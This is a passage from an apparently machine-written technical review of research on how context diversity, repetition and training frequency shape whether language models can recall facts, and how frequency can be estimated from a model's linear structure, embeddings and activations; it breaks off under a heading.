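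One experiment isolates the effect of repeated copies, but in the prompt rather than in training. Fouilhé and colleagues repeated, word for word, the false statement about a capital before asking the question. With two copies, every Pythia model preferred the false capital in 85% to 97% of cases, whereas Pythia-2.8B preferred it in 29% with one copy. The second copy gave no new evidence that the statement was true. However, the models may have been copying recent words, since the smallest one preferred the false capital 97% of the time even when the statement said that it was *not* the capital. The experiment also didn't test two different people making the same false claim, so it doesn't show whether a second source would have influenced the models more than a second copy did.

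## What varied contexts add beyond repetition

A model that trains on reprints of the Velm bridge story can learn to predict "March" from any of the words before it, such as the name of the bridge, the agency's phrase "engineers confirmed on Tuesday", or the traffic figures in the previous sentence. All of these cues work in every copy, so the training loss does not favor the name of the bridge over the others. A question such as "When does the Velm bridge close?" lacks most of these cues, so the model may fail to produce the date.

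Varied contexts make most of these cues unreliable. If the phrase "after a long illness" comes before Ines Tolvay's birthplace only in an obituary, every other document that gives her birthplace strengthens the link from her name to the town but not the link from that phrase. The model can then retrieve the town from her name alone, which almost any new question about her birthplace will contain.

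If this account is right, a fact from more varied contexts should be easier to retrieve with an unfamiliar question than one seen equally often in less varied contexts. The model's activations should also contain the answer as soon as it has processed the subject's name.

### Synthetic biographies

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) tested both predictions on 100,000 invented people. They gave each person a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work, and generated six-sentence biographies from about 50 templates per sentence. They trained a 124-million-parameter model from scratch on the biographies alone, then trained it further on questions and answers about half of the people and tested it on questions about the other half.

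| Biographies of each person | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One wording, sentences in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| One wording, one random order | 4.4% |
| Five wordings, fixed order | 41% |
| One wording, five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

Every training run lasted 80,000 steps and included about 540 biographies per person, whether 540 copies of one text or 108 copies of each of five. The number of exposures therefore can't explain the differences.

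The models trained on a single wording had memorised the biographies. They predicted the first token of each detail from the text before it with more than 99% accuracy, but they couldn't answer questions about the same details. Larger models and 1,350 passes through the data did not help. Only the birth date was a partial exception, and the model gave it correctly for 33% of people. The birth date always came straight after the name in the fixed order, so the model had few other cues to tie it to.

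Probes supported the second prediction. Allen-Zhu and Li tried to read a person's employer from the model's activations at several points in the biography. With one fixed biography per person, accuracy stayed around 2% until the token just before the employer's name, then rose to nearly 100%. The model seems to have used the preceding details jointly, as if being born on 2 October 1996 and studying at MIT implied working at Meta. With five biographies per person, each worded and ordered differently, the probe was almost perfect as soon as the model had processed the person's name.

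However, a model can also learn a fact better when other facts appear in varied contexts. Allen-Zhu and Li added a second group of 100,000 people, each with five reordered biographies, and finetuned the model on questions about this group only. Accuracy for the original people, who still had one biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Adding text from Wikipedia and books did not have this effect. The varied biographies apparently taught the model to attach biographical details to names in general. If a model answers questions about Tolvay easily, this may partly reflect how broadly its training data covers other chemists.

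### Varying diversity while holding frequency fixed

Later experiments, including *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), have reused the synthetic biographies, partly because no fact in them can be derived from another. But a biography has a fairly rigid form, and the experiments show little about what a model learns besides the facts. *Facts in Stats* (Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis, 2025) replaced English with an artificial language to control both the form of the text and what else a model could learn from it. Each of the 100 facts is a pair of tokens that belong together. Each of ten templates generates filler tokens by its own rules and leaves two places for a pair. The researchers chose how many templates each fact appeared in, from one to nine, while every fact appeared about equally often overall.

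After training, they gave a small model the first half of a sequence, including the first token of a pair, and let it write the rest. The model had to put the second token in the right place, choose the correct one, and produce filler that followed the template's rules. All the models eventually did this perfectly for combinations of fact and template that had occurred in training. With unfamiliar combinations, facts from only one or two templates caused errors that depended on how the templates differed:

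| What differs between templates | Effect of low diversity on unfamiliar combinations |
|---|---|
| Rules for the filler | Filler breaks the rules; recall of facts is only slightly delayed |
| Position of the fact | Tokens go in the wrong places and recall fails |
| Both | All three abilities suffer |

Low diversity can thus leave recall intact if another signal, such as a fixed position, indicates where the fact belongs. High diversity can also slow learning. After about 3,000 training steps, facts in an intermediate number of templates had the best recall, and those in many templates caught up only with further training. A fact that appears a few times in the training data, each time in a different setting, may therefore be harder to recall than one that appears as often in fewer settings.

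To find where the failures arise, Behnia and colleagues took components from a model trained with high diversity, froze them, and trained the rest of the model on low-diversity data. They used the templates that differed in both rules and position. In some runs they transplanted the embeddings, which convert each input token into numbers, and in others the attention patterns, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier token. Either transplant largely restored the placement of tokens and the rules of the filler, but neither restored recall. Restoring recall also required transplanting the unembedding layer, which converts the final activations into token probabilities. Transplanting that layer alone did not restore recall.

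This result also shows that misplaced tokens were not the only reason for poor recall. The test counted a fact as wrong if the model added any other fact token, but recall still failed when a transplant had made placement nearly perfect. The model seems to fail both in how it represents the facts and in how it reads them out. It is a tiny model with a vocabulary of three filler tokens, so the components of a large model may well play different roles.

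### New wordings and new kinds of document

Rewording has helped less consistently in larger models trained on ordinary text. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, resumed the pretraining of OLMo-7B and inserted passages about invented entities ten times, 100 steps apart. They repeated some passages word for word and reworded others. Identical copies raised the log probability of the right answers more, even when the test sentence was a paraphrase or required the model to combine several sentences. The model also forgot the identical copies faster, and the two conditions ended at a similar level.

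Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, attribute the disagreement to batch size, the number of text sequences in each parameter update. Allen-Zhu and Li had used batches of 96, and Chang and colleagues batches of 2,048. Lee, Huang and colleagues trained OLMo-2-7B on documents and tested whether it could draw inferences from them. With 64 sequences per batch, repeating the original documents helped for about 20 exposures, after which performance collapsed. Rotating through the original and nine paraphrases kept performance rising until about 40 exposures. With 256 sequences per batch, repetition did nearly as well as paraphrasing. Larger batches contain more unrelated text, which probably also stops the model from fitting one wording too closely.

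Some of the benefit of paraphrases may therefore come from preventing overfitting, which developers can do in other ways. Changing the kind of document had a more robust effect. Lee and colleagues started from 36 scientific papers, court opinions and medical case reports that OLMo-2 had not met before. A language model rewrote each one as a blog post, a textbook chapter and a page of questions and answers. The researchers then resumed OLMo-2-7B's pretraining for 100 steps with 1,024 sequences per batch, keeping the number of tokens about each document equal across conditions. They tested the model with multiple-choice questions:

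| Inserted text | Facts stated in the original | Inferences from the original |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| Original, repeated | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| Original and nine paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Original, paraphrases and new document types | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| New document types only | 42.3% | 50.9% |

In the last condition, the model never trained on the original text, yet it did best on questions drawn from that text's sentences. Repetition still had an advantage in completing statements close to the original wording. After repetition, the model gave the correct phrase an average log probability of −10.0, compared with −12.0 after training on the new document types alone. This fits the shared-content account, in which repetition strengthens the links between a fact and its wording. But the benefit of new document types was small in a billion-parameter model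 and grew with model size, so the account may depend on the model having enough capacity to find what the documents share. An experiment with human-written documents gave similar results but covered only two originals.

The new documents helped even though they added no independent evidence. One model wrote them all, each from a single original. In another comparison, of eleven ways of generating the documents, accuracy did not depend on how much the writing model knew about the subject, and the model with the least measured knowledge produced the most useful documents. A press release that one writer turns into a blog post and a textbook chapter may therefore help recall about as much as coverage by people who checked the facts themselves.

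### Reciting a fact and using it

A model that can recite a fact may still make little use of it. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught invented facts to Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, open models with about 4 and 8 billion parameters. One fact was that Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. The models trained either repeatedly on the same statement in two fixed formats or on 24 varied examples, which included rewordings, questions and answers, consequences of the fact, and contrasts with common knowledge.

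The researchers scored each answer in two ways. Suppose the question is whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Under *strict* scoring, the model has to conclude that the vessel would melt. Under *lenient* scoring, the model only has to mention that Zorvathine melts below −10 °C, even if it never answers the question. The difference between the two accuracies shows how often a model states a fact but fails to use it.

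Lenient accuracy was 26 to 28 percentage points higher than strict accuracy after repetition, but only 3 to 4 points higher after varied examples. The result was similar for both model sizes and, for the smaller model, whether the researchers adjusted all the parameters or only a small added set. The difference came mostly from questions that required the model to apply the fact, combine it with other knowledge, or contrast it with what it had learned earlier.

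Total training was partly matched, with both conditions using 24 update steps of one example each. Extending repetition to 192 steps did not consistently improve the harder kinds of answer, so too little training is an unlikely explanation. The varied examples also included worked consequences, which could have taught the models the inferences being tested. To check this, O'Neill and colleagues trained on 24 prompts that only restated or asked for the fact. At 192 steps, the difference between lenient and strict accuracy still fell from 27.4 to 5.4 points.

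The comparison did not control for how much training changed the parameters. Twenty-four steps on one sentence changed them more than 24 steps on varied examples, and larger changes tend to disrupt more of what a model has already learned. The same language model also wrote the facts, the training examples and the test questions, so the varied examples may have resembled the questions in style. The comparison is good evidence that this method works better than repetition, but weaker evidence that variety in context is the only reason.

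When the researchers taught a model twenty facts one after another, variety also affected how many it could still use at the end. Strict accuracy on the first nineteen was 1% after repetition and 46% after varied examples. Another experiment separately varied the training for an earlier fact and for the ten facts that followed. Using varied examples for the later facts raised accuracy on the earlier one by 37.6 points. Using them for the earlier fact made no clear difference (−2.4 points, 95% confidence interval −9.2 to 4.1). As with the biographies, a fact's usefulness depended on how the model had learned other facts, so whether a fact survives is poor evidence of how varied its own contexts were.

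### Learning a fact and learning to answer

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, separate these influences more cleanly. They trained two copies of Pythia-410M in two stages. In the first stage, one copy read invented capitals only as statements ("The capital of A is B."), while the other read the same facts in five forms, including questions and commands. In the second stage, both copies trained identically on new facts, which appeared only as statements, about eleven times each. The researchers then asked for the new facts in eight ways, six of which appear here:

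| Request | First stage: statements only | First stage: five forms |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| I know that the capital of X is | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |
| X capital: | 0.0% | 22.7% |
| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0% | 97.7% |

The last two forms did not appear in either copy's training data. Quadrupling the second stage gave the first copy more exposures to the statement, but its accuracy on the final form stayed at zero. First-stage training in a single other form ("Capital of A: B."), with deliberately wrong capitals, raised average accuracy on the last two forms to 68%, compared with about 1% without such training. The models had learned a way of responding to requests that they could later apply to facts that appeared in their training only as statements.

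Much of this depended on the activations at the last token before the answer. In the copy trained only on statements, Jang and colleagues replaced these activations in the final form with those from "The capital of X is". Accuracy rose from zero to 96%, and to 95% when the activations came from a sentence about another country. The reverse replacement reduced accuracy on the statement form from 99.7% to 2.3%. They also shifted the activations during second-stage training, without changing the text, and then tested the model normally. Accuracy on "The capital of X:" rose from 2.4% to 94.3%.

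These results complicate the claim that varied contexts are the remedy for facts that a model can recite but not retrieve. Variety helps, but it need not involve the fact in question, and its kind matters. Even many rewordings can leave a fact hard to retrieve if they all lead into the answer in the same way. When the researchers wrote 5% of the new facts in the five request forms, accuracy on the final form reached 38% for other facts that appeared only as statements. When they used paraphrases in statement form instead, accuracy reached only 0.3%.

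The biographies and the capitals probably show two separate requirements. The model must link a fact to its subject, and it must know how to use the fact in the form being tested. In Allen-Zhu and Li's single biographies, the model had learned how to answer questions but had tied the details to the surrounding text. A statement such as "The capital of X is Y" contains little besides X to tie the answer to, so Pythia could learn the right link and still be unable to use it in a list. Varied documents about a fact can meet both requirements. Large models may already meet the second, since they have read many kinds of lists, forms and dialogues. Even Qwen2.5-1.5B, after training only on statements, answered the final form correctly 60% of the time.

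### A test with ten formats

If varied contexts make a fact retrievable in more ways, a researcher without access to the training data might estimate how varied those contexts were by asking the model for the fact in many unrelated formats. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes a related test, which compares a model's accuracy on an original exam question, a reworded version, and a version that describes the people or things involved instead of naming them. The paper interprets a drop in accuracy as a sign that the model relied on familiar wording. But working out who or what a description refers to adds a step, so accuracy on the third version can also drop because the question is harder.

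For Ines Tolvay's birthplace, the ten formats could be a plain question, an unfinished sentence, a "place of birth" field on a form, a table row, an obituary's opening line, a quiz clue, a line of dialogue, a question in French, a true-or-false statement, and a question about which town's registry would hold her birth certificate. The researcher would sample the model's answers to each format many times and calculate the share that are correct, $p_f$. The researcher would also ask the same questions about an invented chemist to estimate how much of each share to subtract as guessing.

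The average of these shares would mix up how well the model knows the fact with how widely it can retrieve it. Suppose it names the right town 90% of the time in three formats and never in the other seven. Its average is 27%, the same as for a fact that it gets right 27% of the time in every format. The first pattern suggests a strong link to a few kinds of wording, and the second a weak link that works everywhere. An effective number of formats separates the two:

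$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_{f=1}^{10}p_f\right)^2}{\sum_{f=1}^{10}p_f^{\,2}}$$

The measure is 3 for the first fact and 10 for the second. It is meaningful only if the model clearly knows the fact in at least one format, because small random successes spread across all ten formats would also give a high value.

Exposure count can still distort the result. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, identical copies also improved performance on paraphrased sentences, so a model may recall a fact it has seen often enough even in formats that only slightly resemble the original wording. It may recall a rare fact only in the easiest formats, even if the fact's few contexts were varied. The researcher should therefore compare facts with similar exposure counts, which again requires the training data or at least a good estimate of frequency.

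The formats are another source of error. Jang and colleagues' second model would have scored well on several of them for facts it had read in only one form. A researcher can reduce this problem by comparing facts of the same kind within one model, such as the birthplaces of two chemists, and by leaving out formats in which the model gets nearly every fact right or nearly every fact wrong. Scores from different models would be hard to compare, since Fouilhé and colleagues found that post-training changes how much models rely on memorised facts, and that the change differs between model families. A very capable model might get every well-known fact right in all ten formats, leaving no differences to measure.

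A training experiment could show whether the test works despite these problems. Researchers could insert invented facts into the training data 10 or 100 times, in one context or in many, and see whether $n_{\text{eff}}$ follows the number of contexts among facts inserted equally often. The experiments described here vary context in training and measure its effect on retrieval, but none uses a finished model's answers to infer how varied a fact's contexts were.

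Even a successful test would not show that a fact's sources are independent. One writer can produce every format a fact might need, as language models did for Lee and colleagues and for O'Neill and colleagues. In synthetic document finetuning, developers likewise implant a chosen claim through many machine-written documents. A model could succeed in all ten formats on both the factory's 400 jobs and Tolvay's birthplace, although the first fact has one source and the second has 300.

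## Estimating training frequency from a model's internal structure

The ten-format test uses only a model's answers. A researcher who has the parameters can also examine how the model calculates each answer. This calculation may differ between rare and frequent facts even when the model gets both right. Merullo and colleagues estimated frequency from how closely a linear formula matches the calculation.

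### Linear relational embeddings

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) developed the formula in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*. One of their relations is "plays the instrument", which links Miles Davis to the trumpet and Cat Stevens to the guitar. When a model processes "Miles Davis plays the", its middle-layer activations at the end of the name form a list of numbers, $s$, which contains information about Davis from the earlier layers. The later layers apply a function $F$ to turn $s$ into another list, $o=F(s)$, from which the model calculates probabilities for the next token.

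$F$ includes many non-linear operations, but it may still behave almost like a straight line over the range of inputs that musicians produce. To find out, Hernandez and colleagues calculated the Jacobian $J_i$ for each of several musicians. This is a table of slopes that gives how much every number in $o$ changes when any number in $s_i$ changes slightly. For inputs close to $s_i$,

$$F(s)\approx F(s_i)+J_i\,(s-s_i)$$

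If $s$ and $o$ were single numbers, the right-hand side would be the tangent to a curve at $s_i$. Averaging the tangents for $n$ musicians (eight in both studies) gives one formula for the whole relation, called a *linear relational embedding*:

$$\text{LRE}(s)=\beta Ws+b,\qquad W=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}J_i,\qquad b=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(F(s_i)-J_i s_i\right)$$

The averaged Jacobian $W$ maps differences between musicians to differences between answers, while the offset $b$ is the same for every musician. The factor $\beta$ scales up $W$, which by itself underestimates how far $o$ moves.

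Two scores measure how good the approximation is. *Faithfulness* is the share of subjects for which the formula and the full model give the same top answer, whether or not that answer is true. *Causality* comes from running the formula backwards. To make the model name the guitar for Miles Davis, the researchers calculate

$$\Delta s=W^{\dagger}(o'-o)$$

where $o'$ is the list the model computes for Cat Stevens and $W^{\dagger}$ is an approximate inverse of $W$. They add $\Delta s$ to the activations for Davis and let the model carry on. The causality score is the share of such edits that switch the model to the intended answer. Both scores check only the first token of an answer.

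In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, faithfulness exceeded 60% for almost half of the 47 relations tested by Hernandez and colleagues. It was low for others, such as the relation between a company and its chief executive, even though the test included only facts that the model recalled correctly. A model can therefore recall a relation's facts correctly without computing the relation in a nearly linear way.

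### Frequent relations are more linear

Merullo and colleagues asked whether training frequency explains why only some relations are linear. They fitted the formula to 25 factual relations, with 10,488 different subjects and objects, in GPT-J and in two OLMo models with about 1 and 7 billion parameters. For the OLMo models, they repeated this at eight points in training, from 41 billion tokens to about 2 trillion. They relied mainly on causality, because faithfulness can be high when a model predicts the same token for almost every subject, as models often do early in training.

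A relation's causality score correlated at r = 0.82 with the average number of times its subjects and objects had appeared together. The correlation was lower with the frequency of the subjects alone (0.66) or the objects alone (0.59). Among eight common-sense relations, such as the color of a fruit's skin, the correlation with co-occurrence was only 0.42, but co-occurrence is a less reliable measure for these relations.

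Causality was consistently above 0.9, which Merullo and colleagues treat as nearly perfect linearity, once the average co-occurrence count passed a threshold:

| Model | Approximate threshold |
|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 1,000 |
| GPT-J | 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B | 4,000 |

Some relations below the thresholds were also nearly linear. The stage of training seemed to make no difference. A relation that passed the threshold within the first 41 billion tokens was very likely to have a high score already, which makes it less plausible that linearity simply comes with longer training. The smallest model needed the most exposure, but three models are too few to establish that size has an effect.

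The thresholds apply to averages over a relation, which can hide large differences between facts. If 19 subject–object pairs occur 10 times each and one pair occurs 20,000 times, the average is about 1,010. The results therefore don't imply that a single fact, such as Ines Tolvay's birthplace, would become linearly readable at its thousandth mention.

Linearity is a useful addition to accuracy because it can differ between relations that a model recalls equally well. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars when given five examples in the prompt, but the relation's causality score was only 44%. The stars and their constellations had appeared together about 21 times on average. A researcher looking only at the answers would have no reason to suspect that the relation was so rare. But such cases were exceptional. In the finished model, accuracy and causality differed by 11 percentage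 points on average, and accuracy also correlated with frequency (0.74).

Frequency may be only one of several causes of linearity. Merullo and colleagues cite a proof by Jiang and colleagues that linear structure arises when the frequencies of subjects and objects meet a certain condition. Even when they don't, the way training adjusts parameters favors linear structure.

### From linearity back to frequency

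If frequent relations are more linear, a researcher might be able to estimate frequency from linearity. This would be most useful for a model whose developer publishes the parameters but not the training text. Merullo and colleagues trained a random forest regression to do this, averaging the estimates of 100 decision trees. They tried two sets of inputs. The first contained the log probability the language model gave to the correct answer and its average accuracy over five trials. The second added the log probability the linear formula gave to the correct answer, faithfulness, causality, and a stricter version of causality that requires the intended answer to become the language model's top prediction.

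They tested each regression on a relation they had left out of its training. Otherwise it could have done well just by identifying the kind of fact, since names within a relation tend to have similar counts (country names are common, star names are rare). An estimate counted as correct if it was within a factor of ten of the true count, so for a name that occurs 1,000 times, any estimate from 100 to 10,000 would pass.

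With the linearity measures, about 70% of the estimates for object names were correct, roughly 30 percentage points more than with log probability and accuracy alone. Averaged on a logarithmic scale, the estimates were off by a factor of about 8, compared with 67 without the linearity measures. The strict causality score contributed most. When the researchers shuffled its values among the test examples, the share of correct estimates fell by about 15 points. Shuffling the faithfulness measures lowered it by about 5 points.

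The regression predicted how often a subject and object appeared together only marginally better than always guessing the average. That guess is already within a factor of ten for most pairs because the counts are so close together. Merullo and colleagues conclude that their measurements probably contain too little information to predict these counts.

This failure matters more for estimating a fact's exposure count than the success with object names does, because the co-occurrence count is a closer proxy for the fact itself. For the fact that Menangle Park is in Australia, the regression estimated that "Australia" occurs about 3 million times in GPT-J's training data, close to the true count of about 3.6 million. Hardly any of those passages can have been about Menangle Park, so the accurate estimate for "Australia" doesn't show how often the training data mentioned where Menangle Park is.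 Applied to Tolvay, the method would mostly estimate how often the name Marrick appears.

### Transfer to another model

To imitate a model with secret training data, Merullo and colleagues fitted the regression on OLMo-7B and applied it to GPT-J, and then did the reverse. They scaled the estimates by the ratio of the two models' training tokens, so the method requires at least a rough idea of how much text the other model trained on. The table gives the share of estimates within a factor of ten:

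| Count to estimate | Fitted on | Tested on | Linearity measures | Log probability and accuracy | Guessing the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | OLMo-7B | GPT-J | 65% | 42% | 31% |
| Object | GPT-J | OLMo-7B | 49% | 41% | 41% |
| Subject with object | OLMo-7B | GPT-J | 76% | 66% | 57% |
| Subject with object | GPT-J | OLMo-7B | 68% | 60% | 67% |

The transfer worked well only from OLMo-7B to GPT-J. In that direction, estimates of object-name frequency based on the linearity measures were more than twice as accurate as guessing the average. In the other direction, they were 8 percentage points more accurate than guessing, which is less than the variation Merullo and colleagues report for either accuracy figure. For co-occurrence, the gain over guessing was 19 points for GPT-J and one point for OLMo-7B. Two models are too few to tell which direction is more typical.

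Individual estimates for GPT-J illustrate the range of errors:

| Subject | Object | Estimated occurrences of object | True occurrences | Off by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Portuguese | 845,406 | 561,005 | 1.5 |
| Will Smith | Caroline Bright | 59 | 48 | 1.2 |
| Prince William | Princess Diana | 5,826 | 27,094 | 4.7 |
| Prince Harry | Princess Diana | 131 | 27,094 | 207 |
| Arcturus | Boötes | 974,550 | 2,817 | 346 |

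The name "Princess Diana" has a single count in the training data, but the regression's two estimates of it differ by a factor of 44, depending on which son's name the researchers used as the subject. The estimate from Prince William counts as a success and the one from Prince Harry as a failure. Merullo and colleagues warn that the choice of subject matters. Combining estimates from several subjects might reduce the problem for a public figure who appears in many facts, but few facts have an object like that.

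The mother relation may be an especially poor basis for an estimate. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) fitted linear relational embeddings to a newer model, OLMo-3-7B, using the same collection of facts. For mothers, the formula agreed with the model only 7% of the time. The scores also check only the first token of each name, and 61% of the mothers' names shared that token with another mother's name. If "Princess Diana" begins with the token "Princess", an answer can be scored as correct without containing anything specific to Diana.

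### What linearity reflects

Rohweder and colleagues also come closest to replicating the link between linearity and frequency, though they did not repeat the regression. Across 28 relations, they compared faithfulness with the number of training documents that mentioned the subject, the object or both. The rank correlation was 0.46 for both together, 0.57 for the object and 0.14 for the subject. Frequency was again related to linearity, but co-occurrence was no longer clearly the strongest correlate. With only 28 relations, the difference between 0.46 and 0.57 means little. Unlike the earlier study, Rohweder and colleagues measured faithfulness instead of causality and examined only the finished model.

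Rohweder and colleagues predicted linearity better with a measure that uses neither frequency nor the relation. They gave the model prompts such as "Brazil is known for" and used the Jacobian to estimate which words it was likely to produce about each subject. They then checked how highly this list ranked the model's answer to a specific question, such as what Brazil's capital is. These rankings correlated with faithfulness at 0.74. The researchers suggest that a relation is linear when its answers are salient, meaning that the subject's name readily brings them up.

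Salience might depend on relative as well as absolute frequency. Faithfulness had a 0.55 correlation with how often documents that name a relation's subjects also name the matching object. Suppose 1,000 documents give Tolvay's birthplace. If only 1,200 documents mention her, her birthplace is one of the main facts about her in the training data. If 100,000 documents mention her, mostly for her chemistry, her birthplace may be far less salient despite having the same exposure count.

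A smaller test from the same study does support a role for frequency among facts that the model knows. OLMo-3-7B gave the correct capital for all 22 countries tested. The linear formula reproduced this answer for 7 of the 9 countries from the original dataset, but for only 5 of the 13 less frequently mentioned countries that Rohweder and colleagues had added. Some of the failures were artefacts of scoring by first token, and the sample is very small.

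Linearity also depends on how it is measured. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) call the Jacobian approximation crude and propose a different probe. They found that linearity differs between models and layers, and that rephrasing a relation can change it. A frequency estimate may therefore depend partly on how the researcher words the prompt.

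Linear structure also predicts what a model can learn from finetuning. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) replaced the answers of known relations with arbitrary labels, such as "crab" for every place in Europe and "zebra" for every place in Asia. They finetuned models on some of the places, without mentioning continents, and tested whether the models gave the right animal for the others. Across 70 relations, the accuracy of a linear probe on the original model correlated with success at r = 0.87 to 0.92 in each of eleven models. After they controlled for recall, the numbers of answers and training subjects, and the subjects' frequency in pretraining text, the correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82. This suggests that linearity reflects more than frequency, although the control may have removed only part of frequency's influence, because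 it used the frequency of subjects, which Merullo and colleagues had found to be a weaker correlate of linearity than co-occurrence.

Context diversity probably also affects linear structure, although Merullo and colleagues speculate otherwise. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment, a probe could read a person's employer from the model's representation at the end of the name only if the model had trained on varied biographies. A linear relational embedding starts from the same representation, so it would presumably also fail if the model had trained on one fixed text. In that case, 1,000 reprints of the Velm bridge story could leave weaker linear structure than 1,000 varied documents about Tolvay, and a regression would underestimate the bridge's exposure count.

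None of these studies records where a document got its information, so they offer no way to distinguish one source from 300. Researchers can estimate frequency from the trace it leaves in a model, but there is no evidence that models use this trace. The causality test changes which instrument the model names, without making the fact seem rarer or more common. Researchers measure how well the linear formula fits by comparing it with the model over many subjects, and they need counts from an open corpus to convert the fit into a frequency. The model does not compute this fit while processing a sentence.

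### Frequency in embeddings and activations

Other signs of frequency are easier to read. A token's embedding is a row of parameters whose length, or norm, changes during training. In *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) used these norms to estimate exposure to the 256 tokens that each stand for a single byte of text. They first related norm to frequency for ordinary tokens, which they counted in public text, and then used that relationship to estimate the byte tokens' frequencies from their norms.

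The norms were a very good indicator of which tokens had never appeared in training. Thirteen byte values cannot occur in valid UTF-8 text, and in all four models that Zhang and colleagues examined, exactly those thirteen rows still had the norms of untrained rows. Estimates for the other bytes were rougher. For Qwen3.8-27B, they were within a factor of four of a second set of estimates, which combined byte counts from public text with assumptions about the training mixture. Neither set gives true counts, because the developer has not published the training data.

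The norm stops rising above a certain frequency, which differs between models, so one norm can correspond to two frequencies. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) reports a similar pattern in OLMo-1B early in training, where output embedding norms rose with token frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences and then declined. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) suggests that embeddings reflect a word's frequency rank more than its raw count. If so, they could indicate which of two words is more common, but not by how much.

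These methods work on tokens, and no row of the parameters corresponds to a fact. Activations are better suited to facts because a model produces them for whole names and sentences. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) cites Kang and colleagues' finding that entities mentioned more often in pretraining tend to produce activations with larger norms. Unlike the fit of a linear formula, this norm is present whenever the model processes the name. But Hernandez and colleagues point out that models rescale activations before later calculations, which removes differences in overall size. Later layers may therefore have little direct access to the norm.

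How common a token is in general text affects a model's predictions. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) describes a direction that corresponds to this frequency in the final activations, just before the model computes its token probabilities. This could help explain why a model guesses "London" for an unfamiliar chemist, but the direction reflects the frequency of the word, not of any fact about her. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco, 2026) found that linear probes could separate real names from invented ones in the Pythia models, although the models' answers were just as specific for the invented names.

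## Telling frequent exposure from recent exposure

A probe can separate real names from invented ones just by detecting whether a name appeared in training. The signal may be stronger for names that appeared often, but it may also be stronger for names that appeared late, because later parameter updates can weaken what earlier ones stored. If the newsletter about Carrow Point was among the last documents in training, the signal for the lighthouse might be as strong as for one that many older documents describe.

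In ordinary pretraining, frequent facts are nearly always recent too. Developers usually shuffle the documents, so suppose that a fact's $n$ mentions fall at random points in the training run. The expected distance from the last mention to the end of training, as a share of the whole run, is

$$\frac{1}{n+1}$$

If a fact's mentions are spread randomly through training, the average gap between its last mention and the end of training is half the run for a fact with one mention, about 9% for ten mentions and 0.1% for 1,000. A probe that separates Ines Tolvay from the lighthouse could therefore be detecting how recently each name appeared rather than how often.

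### Features for known and unknown entities

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into component features, to look for signs of familiarity. They asked Gemma 2 models to complete facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They then searched for features that were active at the end of a name much more often for one group than for the other. The features that best separated the groups were in the middle layers and worked for all four types of entity. One was active for "Michael Jordan" and another for the misspelled "Michael Joordan".

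These labels measure recall, not exposure. A name that appeared 1,000 times in the training data would count as unknown if the model got every tested attribute wrong. The closest test of exposure used the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-entity features were active more often for these songs, but the comparison only separates names that were probably in the training data from names that probably weren't.

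The features also seemed to control behavior. When Ferrando and colleagues added a large multiple of the unknown-entity feature's direction to the activations, Gemma 2 2B declined to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the known-entity direction made it invent details about a non-existent player it would otherwise have declined to discuss.

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, reproduced the main effect but questioned what it means. Adding the unknown-entity direction raised the share of questions the model declined from 33% to 79%, but this pushed the feature far beyond any value they observed on unedited prompts. Setting it to a high but natural value raised the share by only 1.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.2 to 4.2). They also copied natural values between matched questions about known and unknown entities. This reproduced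 12% of the usual difference in refusals for the unknown-entity feature and 5% for the known-entity feature, but neither was distinguishable from zero.

In another test, closer to the question of frequency, they asked about the same thing by a common name and by a rare one, such as the game *Battlefield Play4Free* and its abbreviation "BFP4F". Accuracy was 11.2 points higher with the common name, and the known-entity feature's value was also higher. Copying all the activations at one layer from the end of the common name to the end of the rare one recovered nearly the whole gain in accuracy (10.6 points), but copying only the feature's value recovered none of it (−0.2). The feature tracks how familiar a name is but does not carry the information that improves recall.

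A single feature may be too narrow, so Che and Li also tested the average difference between activations for known and unknown entities. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying the component along this direction reproduced 89% of the difference in refusals, but the reverse edit, which should have removed the difference, removed only 7% of it. The model may hold the same information elsewhere. In Gemma 2, copying reproduced 27% of the difference and the reverse edit removed 61%.

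### Familiarity by degrees

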